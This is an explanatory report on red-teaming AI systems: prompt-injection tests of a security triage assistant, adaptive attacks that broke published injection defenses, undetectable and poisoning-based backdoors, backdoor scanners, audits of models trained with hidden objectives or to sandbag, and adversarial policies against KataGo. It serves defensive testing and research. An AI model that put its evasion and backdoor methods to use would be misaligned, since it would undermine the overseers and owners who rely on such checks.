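In the fourth step, the testers turn each objective into specific signs of failure. The security assistant fails if it rates a serious incident below the escalation threshold, omits relevant evidence of a break-in from the summary, recommends closing the case despite such evidence, or starts a routine procedure when the rules call for escalation. It also fails if it presents the attacker's text as an authoritative reason for a lower rating. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure, nor does a rating that an analyst would have set differently, unless that rating breaks the escalation policy.

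Settling this in advance keeps the testers from counting any odd output as a success and the owner from explaining away a real one. The example is still open to dispute. Suppose the assistant recommends closing a serious case, and the analyst checks the original alert and refuses. The assistant has failed by the criteria above, but the incident was escalated in time, so one could also say that a working safeguard contained a behavioral susceptibility. The owner should decide beforehand whether the test covers the assistant alone or the assistant and analyst together.

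If the test includes the analyst, the testers have to examine what the analyst sees. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard human review as a safeguard that can fail, particularly when the AI system selects the evidence. An analyst who reads only the assistant's summary will have difficulty noticing what it leaves out. The safeguard is stronger if the analyst sees the original alert, knows where each claim came from, and has the time and authority to disagree.

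### Running the attack

The fifth step is to run the attack, either on the live system or on a copy. The live system has the real data, settings and staff, but a successful attack on the assistant could delay the response to a genuine intrusion. A copy is safer, and the testers can reset it before every run. Resetting matters if the assistant stores memories, since text planted in one run could affect the next. OWASP advises using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For the security assistant, a sensible plan is to run most of the attacks on a matching copy connected to a dummy ticket system, then confirm a few harmless ones on the live system while the owner watches.

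The testers begin with a baseline, in which the assistant processes a known serious alert with no planted text. If it doesn't reliably escalate the alert, they can't attribute later failures to the attack. They then add the attacker's text by a feasible route, such as a web page that the assistant looks up, and have the assistant process the same alert again. For text that arrives through retrieval, OWASP recommends checking first that the system retrieves it. Otherwise the testers may conclude that the assistant resisted text it never received.

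Because a language model can respond differently to the same input, the testers repeat both conditions many times. To use invented figures, the assistant might wrongly downgrade the alert in 1 of 100 clean runs and in 18 of 100 runs with planted text. A further set of runs, with harmless text in the same place, would help show whether the attacker's instruction caused the difference or whether any extra text would have done so. (How much confidence such counts deserve is a statistical question, and the answer is less reassuring than it looks when the count is zero.)

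Testers can check some safeguards without involving the model. If the ticket system is supposed to reject any closure that an analyst hasn't approved, a tester can send it an unapproved closure directly. A rejection shows that this check works whatever the model does. If the only safeguard is an instruction telling the assistant to ask an analyst first, the ticket system will accept the closure, and a prompt injection may be enough to make the assistant close a ticket without asking.

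Automated tools suit the repetitive part of this work. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free program that generates and varies attack prompts, sends them to the target and scores the replies. Automation lets testers try many more attacks and estimate how often each one works. Testers can also use it to run long conversations. These need separate tests because, as OWASP notes, a system that resists an attack in a single message may still fail over many turns.

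People are better than automated tools at deciding which harms matter, inventing attacks that combine several weaknesses, and judging specialist answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can score simple things, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in fields like medicine and cybersecurity. In the security-assistant test, a program could easily check whether the ticket's severity had changed, but an experienced analyst would probably have to judge whether the summary had left out something important.

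### Writing the report

In the last step, the testers report the evidence connecting the attacker's action to the failed objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the assistant hallucinated" as a finding because it identifies neither an attacker nor a consequence. The table shows what a report on the security assistant might contain, based on the invented results above.

| What to record | Example entry |
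|---|---|
| Attacker's capability | Outsider with no account, who can publish a web page that the assistant may look up |
| Route | Planted page, retrieved through the assistant's normal search; exact text in a restricted appendix |
| Versions and settings | Versions of the model and its instructions, randomness setting, retrieved documents, memory contents, tool permissions |
| Attempts and successes | 18 wrong downgrades in 100 attacked runs; 1 in 100 clean runs |
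| Objective affected | No downgrade of a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
| Consequence | The incident falls below the escalation threshold, so analysts may respond late to an active intrusion |
| Remedy | Ticket system refuses any downgrade until an analyst has checked the original alert |
| Not tested | Text in email headers; attacks spread over several tickets |

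The versions and settings let somebody else repeat the test, and they also identify the system to which the result applies. (How soon a result expires depends on what changes and how often.)

The last row lists what the testers didn't try. It is easy to leave out, because an owner who has paid for a test would rather read about what it covered, but including it makes it harder for the owner to advertise a narrow test as proof that the whole system is secure. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", and offered a bank of questions to guide such exercises.

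Blocking the planted sentence would be a weak remedy, since a reworded one might still work. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend controls at several points between the attacker and the objective. The owner could label outside text as untrusted, restrict the assistant's tools and require confirmation for a downgrade. Mapping the attack onto ATLAS can help the owner decide where to put these controls. MITRE (2026) did this for attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint may stop several attacks.

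The retest should include ordinary work as well as the original attack. If the owner made the assistant escalate every alert, it would pass the attack test but give the analysts too many false alarms to handle. OWASP calls the check on normal use "positive testing".

The owner must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OWASP's rule, a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and the owner may take detection into account. If a monitor catches a wrongful downgrade within five minutes and an analyst can reverse it before the intruder does any damage, the owner might accept a success rate that would otherwise be too high. There is no agreed scale for this judgment. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that existing scores for software vulnerabilities weren't designed for attacks that work through a model's behavior, so two competent teams could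 rate the same finding differently. Until a common scale exists, the counts and the consequence in the report are more useful to the owner than a label such as "medium".

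## What a test of an opaque model can and cannot show

In the invented report, the security assistant made 18 wrong downgrades in 100 attacked runs and 1 in 100 clean runs. This is good evidence that the attack works, since the usual 95% intervals put the true rate at about 12% to 27% with the planted text and below 6% without it. But the owner will also want to know what caused the failure, whether a repair has removed the cause, and whether the assistant is safe once a later test finds nothing. Nobody can read the answers from the model's weights, so the owner has to rely almost entirely on test results, which are weaker evidence on these questions than they look.

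### Looking for the cause

A learned behavior may not sit in one place as a faulty line of code does, so erasing the part that is visible in the weights may not remove the behavior. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and found a way to read part of the phrase from the weights. Khilar then reset every weight used in that reading to its value before the poisoning, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In a model with 32 layers, no block of four neighboring layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

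Developers who can't locate a fault usually retrain the model on examples of the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested three defenses built this way. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new injections against the retrained model, they succeeded 96% of the time. Their successful attacks on these defenses were often disguised as messages from the system's operator.

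Retraining may have moved the weakness from one wording to another, or the new wordings might well have worked on the original model too. Either way, a retest with the old examples would have missed the weakness. A more demanding kind of retraining generates new attacks against the model as it learns. In research on image classifiers, this gave meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

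Retraining can also hide a weakness from the next tester. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cite a 2024 experiment in which training backdoored language models against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. (Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from finding one.)

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the owner repairs the assistant and the testers then make 300 attempts without a single success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

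$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean attempts, the limit is about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but a system that fails once in 100 attempts would still pass this test about one time in twenty.

A rate of 1% sounds low until the attacker can try repeatedly. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

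$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$$

The table repeats the calculation for tests of other sizes, always taking the highest plausible success rate.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To hold the attacker's chance of success to 5% in the worst case, testers need nearly 60 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker can make. That is practical if a program can send each prompt and score the reply, but not if an analyst has to read every summary. The owner can also limit the attacker's attempts. If a monitor locks the attacker out after five attempts, a 1% success rate per attempt gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success.

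These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and test attempts seldom are. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had a language model audit 24 small medical models, each with one planted flaw, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the three runs on any one model always agreed, so the second and third runs added no information about how often the auditor succeeds. Liu and Yang corrected for this with an effective sample size,

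$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With perfect correlation, 72 runs count as 24. The 95% interval then runs from 80% to 99%, whereas treating the runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%.

The same correction can greatly weaken the evidence from a test in which every attempt failed. Suppose the 300 failed attempts on the security assistant were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas. If all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only ten attempts, and the highest plausible success rate rises from 1% to 26%. They can't estimate the correlation from the results, because 300 failures look the same whether or not the attempts were independent. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of attempts.

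### Attackers who learn from failure

Even with independent attempts, the limit applies only to attacks chosen the way the testers chose theirs. If they drew prompts at random from a published collection, it applies only to prompts drawn at random from that collection. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the success rate can climb from nearly zero to nearly one without any change to the system.

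Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how large this effect can be. They tested 12 published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses. The team used automated methods that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to produce better attacks. One method used the model's internal numbers to calculate changes to an attack. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third used a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested mutations. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

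The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for two defenses that change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. A tester who had seen 1 success in 100 fixed attacks would have put the true rate at no more than about 5%, which would have been correct only for those attacks.

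| Defense | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
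| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it probably came from the attacker's text. Once the search program had a description of this defense, it quickly got around it by telling the model to ignore the planted instruction whenever the model was only summarizing. Keeping the defense secret had therefore given only a little protection.

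The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people working on the same problem are a stronger opponent than most firms will face, so the 100% doesn't show what one determined person would achieve.

The automated figures also come from conditions that favored the attacker. In attacks on the detectors, for example, the search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider might never see. The team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. An owner therefore can't treat 95% as the chance that a real attack on a protected product will succeed. The results do show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a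 defense will stop a capable opponent. They also explain why Nasr and colleagues think the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Backdoors designed to survive testing

The weaknesses discussed so far are accidents of training, but a dishonest supplier can also plant one deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. However, the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it, perhaps by changing the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

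Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses, using two constructions. The simpler one works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check alongside the model. Ordinary applications fail the check, so the original model's answer stands. If the last digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest of it, the check overrides the model and gives whatever answer the company wants.

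The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient tester with black-box access can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The bank would gain practically nothing by running 300 million tests instead of 300. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help the bank or a rival criminal produce another. A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it.

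The other construction remains hidden from a tester with white-box access, but the proof covers a much narrower class of models. In the main case, the model has a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. Training sets only the final weights $w_i$, and the model classifies an input $x$ by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

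The $g_i$ are the random weights and the $b_i$ are random shifts. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the $g_i$ so that adding its secret key to any input moves every cosine by about half a cycle. Each term then changes sign, and so does the total, so the model gives the opposite answer.

A tester could catch this only by telling the company's numbers apart from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that doing so efficiently is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also use lattices to design codes that should resist quantum computers. They give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on the difficulty of detecting a sparse pattern hidden in noise. Both constructions have a practical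 drawback for the criminal, because anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key.

The proofs rule out a general test that would certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors. They do not show that any model in use has an undetectable backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable. Modern language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Researchers have since extended the theory to image models with many layers, as Khilar notes, and have written cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. These attacks still require somebody who can choose the weights or interfere with training.

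An attacker who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the hidden rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure must have learned it from those examples. A defender who has the weights and equally many labeled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

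Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither set of models did better than guessing.

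The result depends on labeled examples, and a defender who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it fire has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko also used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. This worked well enough when up to eight strings had to appear together, though it usually needed more samples, and it mostly failed at ten. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have recovered some of the attacker's inputs.

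### Scanning language models for backdoors

A buyer who wants to check a downloaded model before using it needs a method that starts without examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this purpose. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different settings for how it chooses words. Some of the outputs are pieces of training data, including poisoned examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model's output less varied and very different from usual. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects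 the others, so that the trigger has little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, any single token (a word or piece of a word) from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The buyer can test a close match by typing it in and watching how the model responds, so a positive result is much easier to trust than a negative one.

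According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. These results are encouraging for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. But by the same arithmetic as before, zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, a company that scanned 1,000 clean models would get about 200 false alarms.

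The scanner has more trouble with backdoors whose effects are less predictable. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code when triggered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they rent through an online service. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defense.

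One outside experiment suggests that some backdoors leak poisoned examples far less than the ones Microsoft used. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter produced 512 texts without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment used a single setting and short outputs, so it tested the idea behind the scanner and not the full procedure.

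Khilar's method does not run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model and several clean retrained copies, looking for a token to which the suspect responds unusually strongly. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then acted as the attacker and trained eight more models with a penalty for anything that would raise the method's suspicion score. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked every time. Inventors of detectors rarely publish this kind of attack on their own work, and it is useful that Khilar did, but we can't conclude much about large models from one researcher's preprint on such small ones. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, a research program on detecting backdoors, found that inspecting weights works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones.

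Some backdoors are triggered by what a text means rather than by a fixed phrase. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the text implies that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the bad behavior was.

### How much access testers need

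Weight inspection and Microsoft's scanner are possible only if the owner or supplier hands over the model's files. Experts disagree about whether outside auditors should get this access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should, because white-box access lets auditors calculate stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity, and retrain a copy to see what it can do.

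Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should have at least black-box access. This access gives auditors evidence about the actual system that reflects how it would behave in practice. Auditors can easily repeat queries and use the same method whatever is inside the model, so a regulator could write one standard procedure for many different products. Suppliers also take fewer risks than they would by handing over the weights. Cen and Alur leave open when auditors need more access.

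The two positions are partly compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly on how many serious problems auditors would miss if they had only the minimum, and a few experiments provide some evidence on that.

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing exercise with a language model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This fits what Casper and colleagues would predict, but the exercise involved only one model and four teams. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we also can't tell how much the weights alone contributed.

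It is hard to get reliable rates from blind exercises. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest in which a single team tried to detect which of ten models were deliberately performing badly on tests. The team couldn't repeat the exercise blind once it knew the answers, so the paper claims no quantitative guarantee.

Automated auditors can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote many varied openings for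 the suspect model to continue. Tools that used the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, although they helped somewhat on some groups of models.

Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about counting this against Casper and colleagues. Some tools turned up useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A more skilled investigator might have done better with the same tools. "Black-box access" can also mean quite different things in practice. The best method needed to bypass the normal chat format, which a customer of a commercial service may not be able to do.

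The medical audit by Liu and Yang shows where queries alone are enough. The auditor found nearly all the planted flaws and could describe the two clean neural networks almost equally well with or without their weights. But these models had only 25 inputs, the flaws showed up across many patients, and nobody had hidden them behind a trigger. A short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The auditor also reported many problems that weren't serious, and 15% of the reports that could be checked described something that wasn't in the model. So an owner has to verify an auditor's findings as well as worry about what the auditor missed.

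The right level of access for a penetration test depends on what the owner wants to conclude from it. An attack that testers find with the help of the weights still has to be feasible for the attacker in the threat model. Extra access matters most when the testers find nothing, because the owner has better reason for confidence if the team had the weights and knew the defenses than if it was guessing from outside. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers about every defense in the system.

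## Testing systems trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the tests described so far send a model an input and score the reply. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects what it faces next. A policy that plays a board game may lose because of a move it made 50 turns earlier that looked harmless at the time, and testers who check its moves in single positions could easily miss the mistake.

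A policy's own actions also help decide which situations arise. In training and in ordinary performance tests, it mostly meets the situations that its usual play leads to, so a high average reward is poor evidence about the rest. Suppose we sort the games a policy plays into kinds. Its average result is

$$J = \sum_k d_k\, r_k$$

where $d_k$ is the share of games of kind $k$ and $r_k$ is the policy's average result in them. If the policy always loses one kind of game that comes up once in 100,000 games, this lowers its win rate by 0.001 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice. But an opponent who knows how to bring about that kind of game can raise its share to nearly 100%. The policy then loses almost every game, although nothing about it has changed.

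### Disturbing the inputs or joining the game

An attacker can target a policy by tampering with what it sees, as Huang and colleagues did with the small image changes mentioned earlier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), policies from all three training algorithms were vulnerable, though two seemed to produce more resistant policies. Changes designed for one policy also interfered with others trained on the same game, so an attacker may not need the victim's weights. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found calculated changes about ten times as effective as random noise. Testers who only add noise to a robot's camera feed will therefore greatly overestimate the robot's safety.

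An attacker can also take part as another player. Gleave and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with competing simulated humanoids. Their attacker, called an adversarial policy, controls only its own body and can influence the victim only through what it observes. Eigner and colleagues considered this the most realistic of the reinforcement-learning attacks they surveyed, because the attacker affects only part of the victim's input and doesn't know how the victim makes decisions.

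The threat model determines which kind of attack to test. Someone who has broken into a delivery robot's camera could disturb its inputs, while a hostile driver at a junction can affect another vehicle only through their own driving. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator to test a less direct attack, in which the attacker works through a neutral third party.

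### Training an opponent

Testers train an opponent to find out what a hostile player could do. They first freeze a copy of the policy, called the victim, so that every result belongs to one identifiable version. (A policy that keeps learning after release needs further tests, because it soon differs from the frozen copy.) They then put the victim in a simulator with the opponent, which can make only the moves available to a real attacker. For the delivery robot, the opponent might be a car with realistic steering and brakes. The opponent receives a reward whenever the victim fails, and training updates only the opponent's weights. Over many thousands of games, the opponent becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a failure.

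The testers should set a computing budget beforehand, since an opponent with enough training may win simply by becoming the better player. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, measure robustness partly by the cost of a successful attack. In slightly simplified form,

$$C_q(\pi) = \min_a \{\text{cost of training } a : a \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } q \text{ of games}\}$$

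where $\pi$ is the victim and $a$ is any opponent that uses no more computing power per move than the victim does. A test can only put an upper limit on this cost. If an opponent succeeds after 1,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip working for a day), the true cost is at most 1,000. If it fails, a better training method might still have succeeded in 100.

Next, the testers play new games with the victim on its normal settings and record the success rate, which has the same statistical limits as any other count. They also play the opponent against weaker players, because an opponent that beats a champion but loses to beginners must be exploiting a specific weakness. Finally, they check whether a person or machine could carry out the attack outside the simulator.

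### The attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead, and it plays better when it examines more positions per move.

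The attackers had gray-box access, which is between black-box and white-box access. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they couldn't read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. When the opponent looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Wang and colleagues started their new opponent against an early, weak version of KataGo, because with random weights it would have lost every game to the full program and learned very little. Each time it won more than half its games, they moved it to a stronger version. Later they also let KataGo search further ahead.

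A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first opponent learned to get KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. After its last move, KataGo rated its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won about 1% of the games. Training this opponent took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo with the search turned off.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The opponent lost all 1,000 games of the retest, which would close the finding in a conventional penetration test. But a new opponent trained against the repaired program found a different and more serious weakness. The rule also created a weakness. In some standoffs the best move is to pass, but the rule forced the program to make a losing move instead, and another opponent learned to set up these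 standoffs.

To exploit the more serious weakness, the opponent places a small group of stones as bait, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the ring. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

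Training this opponent took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues, who used a higher estimate for KataGo's training, calculated 10%.

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Simple attacks written by hand also did poorly once KataGo examined as few as four positions per move.

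People could repeat the ring attack because it is a plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used ring attacks on several other leading Go programs. An attack that takes thousands of GPU-days to find can spread as a written description, and the people who use it need no access to the victim's neural network.

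### Three defenses and how they failed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days. Still using a ring, but in a slightly different way, it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

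Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two defenses of their own. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. The second was a new program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings.

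New attackers beat all three defenses.

| Defense | New attacker | Attacker's win rate (positions the victim examined per move) | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
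| Nine rounds of iterated training | Last attacker of the series | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Separately trained ring attack | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents this. The other attacks all use rings, which differ in size, location or contents. A human amateur can defend against any of these attacks almost every time.

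The defenses did make attacks harder. Searching further ahead let the defender prevent almost all of the separately trained attacker's wins, but it had not protected the original KataGo this well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make attacks take too many resources to be practical.

However, the last column of the table can mislead because it includes the computing power used to train the older attacker that each new one started from. The larger-ring attacker needed only about 293 GPU-days beyond its predecessor's training, or 0.7% of the computing power used for the version of KataGo that it beat. The attacker used against the vision transformer needed about 409 extra GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the vision transformer itself. Someone who has kept an older attacker can therefore adapt it to beat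 a newly repaired system with fairly little extra computing power.

Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only faces a copy of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither side uses. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, but haven't shown that this would work. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) reached the same overall conclusion in the conference version of the paper, published in April.

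### Backdoors planted during training

KataGo's ring weakness was accidental, but a policy can also contain a deliberate backdoor, and its trigger may be spread over time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a small patch in a camera image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an attack called BackdooRL, in which an opponent triggers the backdoor by making certain moves in order.

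*PNAct* (2025) points out that a buyer may pay someone else to train a reinforcement learning policy or download one. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that edits the weights after training, so clean training records don't rule out a backdoor.

Even a customer who trains a system in-house can get a backdoor from the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack that a dishonest simulator developer could use. A simulator typically receives the policy's action and returns the next situation, while the customer's own program calculates the reward, so Daze neither sees nor changes the reward. Occasionally, the simulator adds a trigger to what the policy sees. If the policy responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues as normal. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random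 ones for several steps, which usually lowers its reward, so the policy learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best possible policy in the poisoned simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy for the customer's real task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which is true of most tasks worth automating. In five simulated control tasks, the trained policies obeyed the trigger 92% to 99% of the time. Without the trigger, their average rewards were within about 11% of those of clean policies, so a customer who looked only at average reward would have little reason for suspicion.

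Training an opponent is probably a poor way to find these backdoors. The opponent can't discover a trigger it can't produce, such as a patch in the image. It could produce a series of moves, but if the reward comes only after the whole series, the opponent gets no feedback for completing part of it. Rathbun and colleagues found no existing defense that applies directly to Daze, partly because some defenses need clean training data for comparison and the customer has none. They recommend simulators whose code the customer can inspect. Inspection also matters for recovery, because retraining a backdoored policy in the same simulator would presumably plant the backdoor again.

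### From games and simulators to robots

Go is unusually convenient for testers because the simulator is the game itself, and they can play as many games as they can pay for. A robot simulator only approximates the world, so an opponent may learn to exploit an error in the simulator that no real attacker could use.

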